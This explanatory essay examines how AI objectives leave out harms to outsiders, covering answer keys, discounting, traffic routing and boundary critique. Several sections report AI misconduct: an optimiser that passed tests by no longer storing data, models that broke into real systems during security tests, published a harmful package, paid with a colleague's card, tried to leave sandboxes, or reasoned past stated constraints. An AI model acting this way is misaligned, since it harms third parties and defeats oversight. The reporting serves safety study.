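Models trained on the model-written key scored lower in all six pairs of runs. But WordNet omits some synonyms, and the higher-scoring models were both trained and graded against it, so the 18.5-point gap probably overstates the loss. In a cleaner test, models had to give whole numbers that satisfied a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. The model-written keys for that task contained 93% of the valid answers, and training on them lowered scores by 1.9 points.

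In the word task, wrong entries in the key did more damage than omissions. The trained model mostly gave common words, which the key usually included, so only about 12% of its valid answers went unrewarded. Chen and colleagues had also predicted that training would suppress the valid answers missing from the key, but it didn't. The theorem on omitted attributes describes where optimisation ends, and a single pass through the training data may have stopped well short of that.

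Omissions are much harder to find than wrong entries. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, two reviewing models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A reviewer can question an entry on the list, but has to think of a missing one unaided. Cut-off thresholds in life cycle assessment (LCA) miss unlisted flows for the same reason.

Errors in an answer key harm whoever relies on the key or on the model trained with it. A pupil whose valid answer is missing from the key, for example, loses the mark. Chen and colleagues ran a school assessment system in which an evaluator attributed 316 answer-key errors to omissions and 33 to wrong inclusions. That ratio is only a rough guide, since the evaluator confirmed only a quarter of its own fail verdicts on such questions when it graded them again.

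Better models reduce the problem in some tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 could list nearly all the words that met a simple spelling rule when they reasoned before answering, but no such rule generates the synonyms of a word.

### When effects stop counting

A cost t steps in the future has a weight of γᵗ in the objective, so a small change in γ matters a great deal:

| Steps until the cost | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
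|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 1,000 that arrives 500 steps later counts as about 6.6, so an agent would accept it for an immediate gain of 7. Those 500 steps take just over eight minutes if each lasts a second, but more than 16 months if each lasts a day, and by then the people who bear the loss may have had nothing to do with the original decision.

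Designers often choose the discount factor γ to make learning faster or more stable, without meaning to judge how much the future matters. Analysts of corn ethanol at least had to state the period over which they spread land-use emissions, so readers could try a different one.

Counting can also stop abruptly. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analysed agents that have a budget and must stop when it runs out. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it. If the budget is b and the next result is worth R, the agent counts only

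max(−b, R).

Any loss larger than b therefore counts as b. Economists call this limited liability, after the company law that protects shareholders from losing more than they invested.

In their example, an AI assistant has a budget of 10, representing the user's remaining patience, and one answer left to give.

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
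| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent picks the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the person it works for. Increasing the penalty from −100 to −1,000,000 would make no difference, because the agent would still count it as −10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer has to reward something safer instead, in this case by raising the reward for asking for more detail from 1 to more than 9. This works only if some available action can't lead to the bad result.

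A larger budget also helps. With one answer left, the agent switches to the moderate answer once its budget passes 50. But a longer horizon makes an agent with a small budget too cautious, because stopping early would mean losing all the later rewards.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried a similar choice on several language models from 2025. Each model started with $1 and had three rounds in which to choose between a certain $1 and a coin flip for plus or minus $10. The game ended if the money ran out. In the first round, the three reasoning models chose the coin flip when given plenty of time to think and the certain dollar when told to answer quickly. This was an informal trial with a handful of prompts. The coin flip is the correct first choice for a player who never pays the debt, since with the best play afterwards it leads to an average final sum of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting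 with the certain dollar. If somebody else has to cover the debts, the same strategy is worth $1.25 to that person, while taking the certain dollar three times is worth $4.

The person who bears the loss is usually the principal, so the loss isn't an externality in the strict sense. It becomes one if the principal is a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its creditors unpaid.

### Judging results but not means

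Developers once set an AI optimiser to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped saving the data. It regenerated the test values instead, because they followed a predictable pattern. Anyone who used it in practice would have lost whatever they stored.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use this case to explain two kinds of gap. A coding agent revises a program P until an evaluator E, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

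E(P, R, M) = pass.

R stands for the written requirements and M for a model of the conditions in which the program will run. The requirement gap is the difference between R and what people want. The model gap is the difference between M and the real world. In the key-value store, R did not require the program to keep whatever data its users supplied, and M contained only predictable values. Random test values would have narrowed the model gap without adding the missing requirement.

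Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed in an open, changing world. People often recognise bad behaviour without being able to state the rule in advance. For example, a manager may realise only after an agent has paid a large refund that such refunds need human approval. Adding detail to M isn't enough either, because something important may still lie outside the larger model. Even a mathematical proof shows only that P meets R under M. The exceptions are narrow, such as a proof that a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers correctly, which doesn't cover how hot the circuit gets.

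Training can also reward a model for getting a result regardless of how it does so. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic examined how one of its language models, Claude Mythos 5, had reasoned during training. A classifier flagged roughly 2–3% of training episodes because the model had recognised a constraint, argued for getting around it and then broken it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed the constraint.

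### A test environment taken for the whole world

A reward that ignores harm to outsiders is accurate in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. It becomes wrong only when the system's learned behaviour is used in the real world.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search.

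One model attacked a real company and took data from it. Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it before the repository removed it. An internal research model got into another company's system but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. A fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task.

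The tests harmed organisations that had no part in them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations the company had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps in the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed. The requirements didn't include an instruction for the AI models to stop if their surroundings contradicted what they had been told, and the model of the environment was based on the false assumption that it was isolated.

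### Was the fault in the objective or in the judgement?

Anthropic's July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its September assessment withdrew much of that. It found that the models pursued the task recklessly and used biased reasoning to explain away signs that the systems were real. On this account, the models knew enough to stop but judged badly, so a better objective might not have helped.

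Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the incidents with changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show each piece of evidence separately to another copy of Mythos 5 | It judged 79% to come from real systems, against 1% during the incident |
| Add signs that the systems were real, just before the harmful plan | Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the test about as often |
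| Remind Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, immediately before it acts | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Give the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Let the research model give up without a penalty | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

The first two rows support the judgement explanation. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but acknowledging it didn't change what the model did. In another replay, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when a researcher asked why it was going ahead. If the harm were 100 times as bad as failing the exercise, even a 2% chance would have been enough reason to stop.

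The other rows show that the objective also mattered. Stating a boundary stopped most attempts, although the effect faded quickly. The research model gave up readily once there was no penalty for failure.

Anthropic also ran several models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The models faced the same kind of task, so the difference must come largely from the models themselves, which are products of their training. When Anthropic trained a copy of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

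So bad judgement explains the incidents better than a missing line in the instructions. The training objective helped to form that judgement, but how it did so is less clear. Anthropic found no single cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, though they should have if the rewards were steadily reinforcing them.

The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

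### Whose ratings count

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they will prefer. If a share p of raters prefers output A to output B, the usual method sets the difference in reward to

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose 80 of 100 customers prefer a delivery plan with short cuts through residential streets. The difference is ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of the short cuts. If the firm also asks 100 residents and they all prefer the other plan, p, the share of people who prefer the short cuts, falls to 40% and the difference becomes about −0.4. Training would then steer the system away from the short cuts.

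Mythos 5 shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The first was trained on some early tasks meant to teach limits, such as impossible tasks where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second skipped those tasks, and its rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second much more usable. Anthropic concluded that customers would probably agree, and released that version.

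Anthropic now thinks that dropping those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model less well aligned. Although its employees were choosing between two trained models rather than supplying a reward, the boundary worked in the same way. A model that asked too many questions could inconvenience them, but they were unlikely to be affected by any harm it might do to another company. Anthropic also compared the versions on alignment tests, which should have reflected outsiders' interests. The second version did slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

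### Side effects in coding and computer-use agents

Models also cross boundaries in work unrelated to security. Anthropic set up coding tasks, such as software and data engineering, that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its simulated sandbox, the closed area it was meant to work in. The table compares the results with those from the simulated security incident.

| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox in coding tasks | Did severe harm in the security simulation |
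|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks, but it did severe harm in a third of the security runs. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another. These figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models also did severe harm only when they correctly concluded that the environment was simulated.

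For computer use, the measurements come from training on mock websites and applications. Some tasks had flaws that made the intended solution impossible, and models responded by inventing data, guessing passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one case Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic counted the episodes in which a model excused such an act on the grounds that its surroundings weren't real. In the affected types of task, these made up 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training, 0.14% late in its training and 0.022% late in Mythos 5.1's training. The count excludes reckless acts that a model didn't try to excuse.

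### Incomplete contracts and unstated norms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who compared rewards with incomplete contracts, consider misspecified rewards routine and largely unavoidable rather than a result of careless design. The key-value store's developers didn't think to require storage, and Qwen2.5-14B couldn't list every synonym. Other gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may leave a term open because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. AI developers similarly release a system and revise its rewards afterwards, but in their case outsiders may bear the harm in the meantime.

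Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, the buyer doesn't have to pay for rotten ones, even if the contract never mentions rot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed in 2018 that researchers build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

Language models may already do much of this. They are trained on a vast amount of human writing, which covers races, theft and other people's property, whereas the boat-racing system had no concept of finishing as the purpose of a race. Mythos 5 stated the missing term during its incident, writing that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated.

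This reply to the incomplete-contract argument is therefore right that models often know the unstated norm, but they may not apply it. Krentsel and colleagues make a similar point about coding agents, which have broad knowledge but can't be relied on to use it when the requirements leave something out. In the dispute over peas, a court can decide whether the implied term applies, whereas Mythos 5 had to decide whether the norm applied while it was also trying to finish the task.

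Models can also add requirements that nobody wants. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to write tests for 164 programming problems, 70% of the test suites ran properly but rejected a correct solution, because the model had either got the expected result wrong or invented a requirement. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes up a rule to drop duplicate refund requests without telling anyone, so a customer owed two identical refunds would receive only one.

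## Objectives drawn around one user or one agent

A navigation app can give every driver the fastest route available and still make the average journey take longer. It works out each route separately and treats other cars as part of the road conditions, so it doesn't count the delay each driver causes the others. The same thing can happen when several AI agents, each working for a different person, share a budget or calendar.

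### A choice between two roads

Pigou was probably the first to note this inefficiency, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017). His example has two roads between the same two towns. Suppose the wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow road takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it.

The narrow road is never the slower one, so an agent that minimises its own driver's time will choose it. If every driver has such an agent, x reaches 1 and everyone takes 60 minutes. The average journey takes

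T(x) = x · 60x + (1 − x) · 60,

which is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals 45 minutes. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, so nobody is worse off than before. But the split doesn't last, because any agent on the wide road can cut its driver's journey from 60 minutes to about 30 by switching.

Each agent counts only half of the travel time its choice adds. One more car on the narrow road spends 60x minutes there and slightly delays each of the other cars, by another 60x minutes in total. If the agents counted both, they would put the narrow road at 120x minutes and stop preferring it at x = 0.5.

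Each driver's delay is included in some agent's objective, but not in the objective of the agent that caused it. No agent's objective includes the noise for people living along the narrow road. Pooling all the drivers' objectives would fix the congestion but still leave out the residents.

Selfish routing makes the average journey in Pigou's example a third longer than necessary. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that the proportional loss is never larger in any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. With steeper curves it can be much larger. If the narrow road took 60x⁴ minutes, selfish drivers would still average 60 minutes, but the best split would average 28. Real cities may lose less. One estimate for Singapore puts the upper limit on the ratio of selfish to optimal travel time between 1.11 and 1.22, compared with 1.33 in Pigou's example.

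### Navigation apps and the town of Leonia

Navigation apps do help the people who use them. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), a team mostly from Google, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City. They estimated that users save 6.5% of their travel time on average, and that those the app moves to a different route save 12.5%.

People along the new routes bear the harm. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) mentions noise and pollution in residential areas, danger outside schools, traffic jams that block access to hospitals, and repair bills for roads not planned for through traffic.

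Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reported that apps such as Waze regularly steered thousands of cars a day into the town, which had 18 police officers. In January 2018 Leonia banned non-residents from most of its roads during rush hours. The evidence that apps caused the traffic comes largely from the town's police chief, and drivers had used Leonia as a detour for decades.

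A state judge soon struck down the ban because the town had not obtained permission from New Jersey's transport department, according to Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. About two years after the closures began, CBS News' *Leonia Wins Appeal In Legal Battle Over Restricting Traffic On Residential Streets* reported that an appeals court had ruled in Leonia's favor, finding that the department had not investigated adequately before declaring the restrictions invalid.

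### What the town could change

Kulynych and colleagues, who proposed the measure ΔB, also looked for a remedy that didn't need Waze's cooperation. They call such remedies protective optimization technologies. With these, the people affected by a system change its inputs so that its optimisation leads to less harm.

For Waze, the relevant input is travel time. Kulynych and colleagues assumed that the app sends drivers through a town whenever any path across it is faster than the highway. A town can slow its streets with speed bumps, stop signs, traffic lights or lower limits, but each change also inconveniences residents. They therefore searched for the cheapest set of streets to slow:

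minimise the total length of the slowed streets, so that every path across town takes at least t*,

where t* is the journey time on the highway. Suppose there are two ways across town, taking 4 and 4.5 minutes, and both use the same two-minute stretch of Main Street. Making that stretch take 50% longer adds a minute to each. One change then keeps drivers on the highway until the highway takes more than 5 minutes.

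The search was run on maps of three towns that had reported problems with Waze. In Leonia, which has 251 junctions, the app starts sending drivers through town when highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town can increase the travel time on any street by up to 25%, it can keep them out until highway speeds fall to 26 mph. A 75% limit lowers that threshold to 19 mph. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, the 75% limit lowers the threshold from 16 mph to about 10 mph. The search also found a solution for Fremont, California, which has more than 9,000 junctions.

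These figures come from map data and estimated travel times, and none of the towns rebuilt its streets to test them. The bigger slowdowns made residents' journeys noticeably longer, particularly in Lieusaint. If traffic on the highway stops completely, driving through town is faster whatever the town does.

A town's plan also has a boundary, which includes its residents' streets but not those of the next town, where the cars will probably go instead. If the next town then slows its streets too, residents of both towns have longer journeys and the traffic goes to whichever town did less. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their plan shifts the harm, and warn that in an arms race those with the most knowledge and resources would have the most leverage.

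Their other case study has a similar drawback. They simulated a bank that uses past loans to train a model for judging applications. A group of volunteers took out and repaid ten carefully chosen loans, which added 1.25% to the training data. This cut the number of wrongly refused applicants in a disadvantaged group by nine, but it also led the bank to approve more loans that people would not repay.

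Deliberate delays can sometimes help drivers as a whole. In the two-road example, if a road authority could make the narrow road take more than 60 minutes whenever more than half the drivers used it, no further agent would switch to it, and the average journey would fall to 45 minutes. An authority usually has to choose its delays before it knows how much traffic will come. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, proved that even without knowing the traffic in advance, well-chosen delays on two parallel roads cut the worst-case ratio from 1.33 to about 1.19.

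### Fleets of self-driving cars

A fleet's developer can change the objective itself. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt and replaced 40% of the human drivers with self-driving cars. Each car learned its route over 10,000 simulated days, with the reward

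r = −(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to everyone else).

To measure the second term, they reran the day's traffic without that car. The table compares travel times with those before the self-driving cars arrived.

| Weight on others' delay, β | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% slower | 3.7% faster | 0.5% faster |
| 0.1 | 1.1% slower | 3.8% faster | 0.9% faster |
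| 0.2 | 1.0% slower | 2.5% faster | 0.4% faster |

A small weight on others' delay reduced the harm to human drivers by about a third. Psarou and colleagues also report that the self-driving cars did better, but the gain of 0.05 percentage points is much smaller than the variation between runs.

The last row is surprising because counting others' delay in full (β = 1) gives the best total in the two-road example, but in Ingolstadt the total was already getting worse at β = 0.2. A correct formula for an externality can still make a poor training reward. A likely reason in this case is that hundreds of cars were learning at once from a noisy signal, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

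Individual passengers also have little reason to want the broader objective. When only the 10% of self-driving cars with the most influence on traffic counted others' delay, their journeys became 0.2% slower, while the selfish cars' journeys became 4.2% faster.

A fleet affects more than travel time. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, groups the externalities of autonomous vehicles into six types: physical and economic mobility, the environment, local communities, infrastructure, private business and traffic laws. For all but traffic laws, he offers simple proxies that a routing program could optimise. The pollution proxy adds a small penalty for each second a person is near the exhaust, and the penalty falls with the square of their distance from it. The proxy for an open-air market is the average number of shops that a simulated pedestrian manages to visit between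 passing cars.

Gilbert distinguishes these immediate effects from slower ones. If cars make the market unpleasant, people stop coming and it may close. A fleet that always picks the smoothest road spreads wear evenly, so every road needs repair at the same time.

He argues that a crude proxy is better than ignoring an externality. But adding a proxy can create new omissions. His pollution measure would steer cars towards thinly populated streets, where a few households could get most of the fumes. He recognises another problem with his proxy for healthy eating, which counts how many people would choose a good food shop given the travel times. A fleet could raise that score by making unhealthy food hard to reach, which he says people might see as paternalistic.

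### One agent each, or one for everyone

AI agents that share computers and calendars can interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 invented scenarios where several users wanted more than a shared resource could provide. Either a single coordinator served all the users, or each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to message the other agents.

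The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, with messages allowed. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the maximum possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the patient whose slot they took was rebooked.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI computing | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | 92% | 81% |
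| A clinic's full calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a request specific to one user, such as an early meal to fit a medication schedule, about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget fell to 7% of the best result.

Some of the damage looks like the congestion problem. In the computing setting, agents from OpenAI and Alibaba killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Yet the group usually scored higher in episodes with such interference, so its total doesn't capture everything users would mind.

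Much of the rest has little to do with selfish objectives. When the number of agents sharing the budget rose from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message was visible to that agent only 47–67% of the time.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the coordinator serves everyone and sees everyone's request. The clinic results show that separate agents can outperform the coordinator even when each serves only one patient. Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents not to fob off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

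Agents can waste a resource because they are too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. Giving each agent a different number gave otherwise identical agents a way to make different choices. This raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs in one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 in another. Giving all nine the same number helped little or made the result worse.

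### When a subtask becomes the boundary

Agents that share a goal can still cause a harm that none of them takes into account. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both.

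Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. But capability didn't predict the gap in general. On a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

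Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. The coders kept to their own modules, and fewer teams than single agents ran the whole program on real data or fixed the harm they found. Across all the models, the single agent caught 24 points more cases than the team. Adjusting statistically for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points.

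That is good evidence but not proof, because another model judged these behaviours from the transcripts, and a regression can't rule out a common cause. The same behaviours consistently explained the recommender gap only for Opus 4.7.

They then tried changing how the team worked. These are the average gains over the ordinary team on the sepsis task:

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught, percentage points |
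|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 |
| One coder in charge of safety for the whole program | 26 |
| Specification and safety lead together | 32 |

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Combining the specification with a safety lead also worked best on the recommender, and a similar arrangement worked best on a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals. Catching more sepsis also means treating more people at greater expense, so these changes are improvements only to someone who thinks the single agent struck the better balance.

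### A planner, or prices, rules and bargains

One objective covering everyone could remedy the problems that narrow objectives cause, but whoever runs it has to see everyone's plans and decide whose journey or job comes second. In the two-road example, half the drivers must take the 60-minute road, and an objective that adds up travel times gives no basis for choosing which half. Gilbert makes a related point about local businesses, which could flourish or fail depending on how a fleet routes its cars. He thinks such trade-offs should be decided collectively, since otherwise the decisions will be arbitrary or private.

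Google Research tested a mild form of central planning on real roads in a study published in *Nature Cities*. For six months in ten American cities, Google Maps alternated daily between its normal routing and a version that steered some trips away from congested stretches. Speeds on those stretches rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5–1%. The new version favoured alternatives with similar travel times and road types, which should limit the number of trips it sent down residential streets. This is much better evidence than a simulation, but the gains are small, and a company chose which roads to relieve.

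A price can achieve the same result with less information about individuals. If the narrow road had a toll that drivers considered as bad as 30 extra minutes of travel, they would split evenly between the roads, and each driver could decide whether to pay. Someone would still have to work out the right toll, and poorer drivers would probably end up on the slow road.

Bargaining looks more promising for AI agents than it did for the people in Coase's examples because agents can exchange messages so easily, but *Worse Together* shows that easy communication isn't enough. In the group bookings, an agent made an unfounded claim about somebody in more than half of the Claude teams' episodes. However, the scenarios were a weak test of bargaining because they didn't centre on payments or binding agreements.

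Paliskara and colleagues found that a simple rule helped failed group bookings more than a lead agent did. When they reran the bookings with Opus 5, 46% succeeded with nothing changed, 47% when only a lead agent could place the order, and 73% when a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a lead as with one. With the computing budget, however, adding a lead improved the results at every team size, so central direction seems most useful when somebody has to rank competing jobs.

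All these remedies were for users who had an agent of their own. The drivers' apps did not act for Leonia's residents, so any toll, message or queue between drivers' agents would have left them out unless someone with authority over the roads acted on their behalf.

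## Who decides what counts: boundary critique

Navigation apps sent drivers through Leonia to minimise the drivers' travel time. Nobody asked the town's residents what the apps should minimise, and residents learned of the choice when traffic appeared on their streets. Systems thinkers, who study how the parts of a situation affect one another, have argued since the 1960s about how to choose what to count. They disagree about whether planners should try to take more into account or be more open about what they leave out.

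### From widening the boundary to questioning it

C. West Churchman, a systems theorist at Berkeley, wrote in 1968 that systems thinking starts when people look at a situation as someone else sees it. He wanted planners to keep widening their account of a problem until they could see the whole system around it. Midgley (2015), in *Systemic Intervention*, explains that because people's values determine where they draw a boundary, Churchman thought the most ethical plan was one that pushed the boundary out as far as planners could without losing their grasp of the problem.

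Werner Ulrich wrote *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983) while working with Churchman between 1976 and 1980, according to Elstob's 1998 review of the same title. He shared Churchman's concern for people outside the boundary but gave up on trying to see the whole system. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) quote his conclusion from working as a policy analyst that there is always more to sweep in. If completeness were the test, he argued, the best systems thinker would be whoever took on the biggest problem. He preferred to judge planners by how openly they handled the boundary they had drawn.

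Boundary critique is the core of Ulrich's method, which he called critical systems heuristics. People using it expose a plan's boundary judgements, ask who gains and loses by them, and consider how the plan would look if those judgements were different.

Every description of a situation is selective. Ulrich and Reynolds argue that it becomes partial once people act on it, because it then serves some people better than others. The delivery firm's formula G starts to favour the firm over the residents only when the routing agent sends out vans to maximise it.

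### People in the margin

Gerald Midgley, a systems researcher at the University of Hull, has written since 1992 about why disputes over a boundary can last so long. In his model, one group draws a narrow (primary) boundary and another draws a wider (secondary) one. Some people and issues fall between the two boundaries, so the second group cares about them and the first does not.

Others then honour or disparage these people, giving them what Midgley calls a "sacred" or "profane" status. The two groups rarely agree on which status is right, but one view can become part of an institution's routines. If the people in the margin are routinely treated as profane, everyone has an excuse to ignore them and the narrow boundary stays in place, whereas treating them as sacred helps the wider boundary gain support.

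Suppose the delivery firm cares about its customers, while a road safety group also cares about the residents. The firm's staff might label residents' complaints "nuisance contacts" and close them automatically, so that nobody has to decide again that residents don't matter. A program trained on those records would probably learn to apply the same label. If the town officially designated the residents' streets "quiet streets", a firm that ignored the residents would have to explain itself.

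In the late 1990s Midgley and his colleagues helped to design services for children under sixteen who were living on the streets. Adults tend to regard children as less rational, and many of these children survived by begging, petty crime or prostitution, which made them easy to dismiss. The researchers let the children work where the professionals couldn't hear them. They also gave both groups the same planning methods, so that the professionals couldn't treat their own plan as the only proper one.

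*Stretching the Concept of Boundary* notes that the two approaches look similar at first, but that Midgley traces conflict to the different ethics people hold inside each boundary. This helps explain why people may keep a boundary even after it has been exposed. The firm's staff could know that they ignore the residents and still think they are right to do so.

### Why an expert cannot settle the boundary

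Facts, values and boundary judgements depend on one another. Ulrich's *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* calls this the "eternal triangle". If the delivery firm draws its boundary around the vans, the relevant facts are fuel use and delivery times, and the obvious value is speed. If the firm extends the boundary to the houses, noise becomes a relevant fact and somebody has to judge what quiet is worth. If residents say they care most about children playing outside, the firm needs facts that a noise meter can't record, such as how many parents now keep their children indoors.

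An acoustics engineer can measure noise, but the measurement can't show that noise should be counted. The cut-off rules of life cycle assessment (LCA) have the same limit, because an analyst who tests flows by mass or energy has already decided that mass or energy determines which flows matter.

Ulrich concludes that experts and lay people "meet as equals" when they discuss boundary judgements. Critics of a plan only have to ask a question that exposes an assumption, not predict the plan's effects better than the planners can. In one of his examples, planners want to introduce a new farming method in a poor region of Guyana, and a local person asks who there will have the means and skills to use it.

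This equality has limits. Residents are as entitled as the firm to judge that sleep matters, but the firm knows far more about where its vans go. Ulrich and Reynolds accept that working out the consequences of a plan may take professional help. A resident who doesn't know that a program picked her street also can't question that choice.

### The twelve questions applied to the delivery firm

Ulrich's twelve questions fall into four groups, covering a plan's sources of motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. In each group, the first question is about a role, the second is about what matters to people in that role, and the third is about a difficulty that arises when such concerns conflict.

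Questions 1 to 9 are about the people involved in a plan, and questions 10 to 12 are about people it affects who have no part in it. One person can be both, like a resident who orders parcels. Ulrich (2018), in *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique*, makes a related distinction between the "primary system of concern" and the "context of application", which includes effects on third parties. These effects are close to externalities. But Ulrich also wants someone to speak for future generations and non-human nature, which could never take part in one of Coase's bargains.

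People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The "ought" answers show the standpoint a person is judging from. Ulrich and Reynolds suggest that beginners start with them, because groups usually find it easier to share hopes than to agree on what is wrong. The "ought" answers below come from an imagined resident who also orders parcels. A driver paid by the parcel might answer differently.

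| Group | Question | Is | Ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Whose interests does the plan serve? | The firm's and its customers' | The residents' too |
| | 2. What is its purpose? | Fast, cheap deliveries | Deliveries that leave the streets pleasant to live in |
| | 3. What measures success? | G | G − H |
| Power | 4. Who can change that measure? | The firm's managers | Managers and elected residents together |
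| | 5. What do the decision-makers control? | Vans, software and choice of streets | Vans and software |
| | 6. What is beyond their control? | Traffic and orders | Also a cap on x, set by the town |
| Knowledge | 7. Who counts as an expert? | Software engineers | Also residents and a noise specialist |
| | 8. What knowledge counts? | Fuel use and delivery times | Also noise, near misses and lost sleep |
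| | 9. What is supposed to guarantee success? | The agent's score | Independent counts of vans and noise |
| Legitimacy | 10. Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | Nobody | Someone for the children and someone for neighbouring streets |
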